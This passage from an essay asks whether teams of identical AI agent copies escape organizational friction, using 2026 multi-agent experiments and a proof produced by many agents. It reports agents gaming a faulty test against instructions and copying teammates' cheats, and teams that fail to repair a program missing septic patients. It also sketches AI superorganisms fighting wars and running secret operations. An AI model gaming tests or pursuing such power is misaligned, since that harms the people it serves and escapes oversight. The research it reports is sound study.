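Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but five points or less for two weaker models.

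Srinivasan's group attributes much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they found that it missed sick patients. Averaged over the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference fell to four points once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical comparison, so it can't prove that those behaviors caused the gap. The link was weaker in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

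Several obvious remedies, including a group chat and having agents review one another's code, didn't work reliably. The most reliable remedy made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and had the manager write a safety document for everyone. This combination brought teams back to about the level of single agents on the sepsis task. This kind of friction therefore looks removable, but somebody has to design the organization that removes it, even when its members are identical.

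Goals can also shift while agents work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code failed, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Agents in teams could see their teammates' earlier submissions. The table gives results from several of the experiments.

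| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbors. With one planted cheater, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. No agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

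Vaid's results offer some support for Shulman's idea of restarting copies. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. A restart seems to remove most of the bad influence, but the employer would also lose whatever the old copy had learned about the project and not written down.

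### When copies all make the same choice

Copies that read an order the same way won't argue about what it means. But if the order is ambiguous, they may all make the same wrong guess, and none of them will object. Voting among several runs of one model also can't remove the errors they share.

Some jobs need members of a group to do different things. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose each day between two identical roads. A road carrying n of the 50 drivers takes

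20 + 80 · n/50 minutes,

so the average trip is shortest, at 60 minutes, when the drivers split evenly. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini and saw their own travel times for the past five days. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence, warning that many drivers were likely to switch to that road and might crowd it. The average rose to 95 minutes.

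Nearly every agent stayed on the crowded road because it reasoned that the others would switch. The trip took 95 minutes with 47 agents on that road and three on the other, and any agent that switched alone would have arrived in 26. The agents were still making the same mistake after 100 rounds. If each had flipped a coin, trips would have averaged 61 minutes.

Groups of 20 people who got the same warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people habitually followed the warning and others habitually went against it, which may be why the groups stayed balanced across the roads. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. An enemy could exploit predictable copies in much the same way, though the people in these groups weren't trying to harm the agents.

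The effect varied between models. The warning added only three to five minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before choosing, its average fell to 70 to 75 minutes. But copies of GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road even without the warning when reasoning was on. The instructions also asked all agents to think about how others might react, which may have encouraged this kind of second-guessing.

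A similar problem appears when the shared information is good news. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had agents send jobs to two servers, one of which had just recovered from a failure. At the last step, nine jobs remained, of which the recovered server could process six and the other server could process two. After agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 saw a record that the recovered server was working, all nine agents chose it in all 24 trials, so they completed six jobs when eight were possible. Each agent had a two-in-three chance of success there, but would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched to the other server.

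This friction is easy to reduce. Ezaki's group gave each agent a different number, without saying what it was for. Two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, then spread their requests better and completed more jobs. Independent random choices would help too. If each of the nine agents had picked the less popular server with a probability of 30%, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average. Copies can therefore get much of the benefit of variety from a list of numbers or a random draw, if someone has noticed that the job requires variety.

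### Fatigue and the speed of messages

The premise about fatigue and fear is the strongest of the four. Clausewitz thought danger and physical exertion might be the greatest causes of friction, and neither affects software. Agents have something like fatigue, since their error rates can rise as the record of a long task grows. Shulman's remedy of starting fresh copies addresses this problem well, but the machines the copies depend on will still break down, overheat and run out of fuel.

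Fast communication has limited benefit, because a message is useful only if the agent that needs it reads it in time. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams in which each agent served a different user. In one setting, agents arranged a group order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was sent to the agent that placed the final order in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but it was in that agent's prompt at the time of ordering in only 47% to 67%, and the rest of the time the message was still waiting to be read.

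When failed cases were rerun unchanged, Claude Opus 5 honored the request in 45.5% of them. The figure rose to 73.1% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. This block is simple to engineer, but it makes every agent wait for its messages.

Teams sometimes failed even when an agent had the necessary information. In another setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, and facts about one patient could arrive over several calls. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5's teams failed to book in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run. Clearer booking instructions raised the teams' overall success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent that handled every caller with the original instructions.

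The agents in *Worse Together* had no common goal, so the study is weaker evidence about copies than the sepsis experiment is. But some of its failures don't look like conflicts of interest. In a setting where researchers shared a computing budget, the share of agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Adding an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own improved results at every team size.

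Faster copies would still have too many messages to read. Suppose each of 1,000 copies sends every other copy a 100-token update every minute. Each copy must then read almost 100,000 tokens a minute, which would fill a million-token context window in about ten minutes. With 10,000 copies, the window would fill in about one minute. Stronger AI could have far larger windows, but the number of messages grows with the square of the number of copies. In a large enough group, copies would need managers, departments and summaries, as people do. Every summary leaves something out, so information would again be spread unevenly, which is Watts's second source of friction.

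An enemy can also cut communications. Being identical helps the copies here, because one that has lost contact can predict what another will do by considering what it would do in the same position. A human officer has to guess at the thinking of a colleague with a different temperament. But the copy's prediction works only as far as both copies have seen the same things. If only one has seen the enemy cross the river, they may make different plans, and each may wrongly expect the other to follow the same plan as itself.

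### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The best evidence for large teams of copies comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether they could break down by producing infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, took about 88 hours to prove that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In all their work on the problem, OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars."

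OpenAI directed its identical agents rather than leaving them to organize themselves. It gave groups different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down. It also encouraged groups to try a variety of approaches. Later it used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and passed them on. After about 100 agents had solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents over from other problems. In effect, it supplied the variety that the drivers lacked and the direction that the sepsis teams lacked. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed the approach that the AI used.

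The task was also unusually tolerant of failure, because only one line of work had to succeed. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of finding the key idea, the chance that at least one would find it was more than 99.99%. If a plan instead needed all 10,000 agents to succeed, each could fail only about once in a million times for the plan to have a 99% chance of working.

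A failed attempt at a proof also does no harm beyond the computing it uses. An agent can abandon a wrong idea and start again, whereas an army can't take back an attack. The equations stay the same while the agents work, and no enemy tries to mislead the agents. Everything they needed was available from the start or could be worked out. They could also check the result, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

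Each of these features removes one of Watts's sources of friction or limits the harm it does. The result shows that huge teams of agents can do brilliant work under such conditions, which probably also hold for much of software, chip design and other work that a program can test. It's much weaker evidence about war, politics or running a business, where mistakes have consequences and other people respond to them.

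### How much less friction is enough?

Someone who believes copies have an advantage can reply that an army doesn't need zero friction to win, only less than its enemy. Watts agrees, arguing that the difference in friction between the two sides decides combat and that even a small difference can have huge consequences. Suppose each side needs ten things to go right, and one side manages each of them 90% of the time and the other 80%. The first side gets all ten right 35% of the time and the second 11%, so the first is more than three times as likely to succeed.

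Copies might also tolerate friction that would stop people. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, but would then suffer a retaliation that kills 90% of its own population. That would be a catastrophe for people who value their own lives, but a superorganism could regard it as a normal replacement of copies, since it would rebuild its numbers using what it had captured. An organization with expendable members can tolerate frequent failure, as OpenAI could tolerate thousands of failed attempts at a proof.

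With this reply, much of the argument holds. Copies that had better information, never tired and were easy to replace would have a large advantage over a human organization in a long contest where both sides make mistakes and recover from them. Having less friction than the enemy helps less with a plan that has to work the first time, because a single failure can be enough to warn them. If 10,000 copies prepare a secret operation, and each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of giving it away, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%.

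The copies are also not guaranteed an advantage over people. In the road experiment, the agents had more trouble than the people, and the people gained from it. If all the copies respond to a trick in the same way, a human opponent who discovers this could use it against all of them at once.

### Can today's teams predict stronger agents?

Present agents may be a poor guide to superintelligent ones, just as a team of children is a poor guide to a team of engineers. These problems might soon disappear if teamwork improved steadily with ability, but the evidence so far shows no such trend. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task but the smallest on the news task, where its gap was three points and those of the other four models were 12 to 17. Reasoning made one model a better driver, but agents running a newer model with reasoning crowded onto a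 single road.

Training seems to matter as well as ability. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one good result doesn't show that a developer has solved the problem.

Much of this friction will probably be temporary, because the remedies are simple. A manager could quickly think of a lead agent, a list of different numbers or a rule about reading messages. A superintelligent AI that could outthink every human strategist would presumably anticipate such problems and organize its copies to avoid them, for instance by assigning one to check the finished work.

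That reasoning covers failures of organization, but not facts that no copy has observed, errors that double faster than anyone can measure them, or decisions that an opponent hasn't made yet. Greater intelligence would help copies gather facts sooner and prepare for more possibilities, but the opponent may have its own AI working to defeat those preparations. Researchers could look for this difference now by giving successive generations of models the same team tasks with and without an adversary who hides or changes some of the facts.
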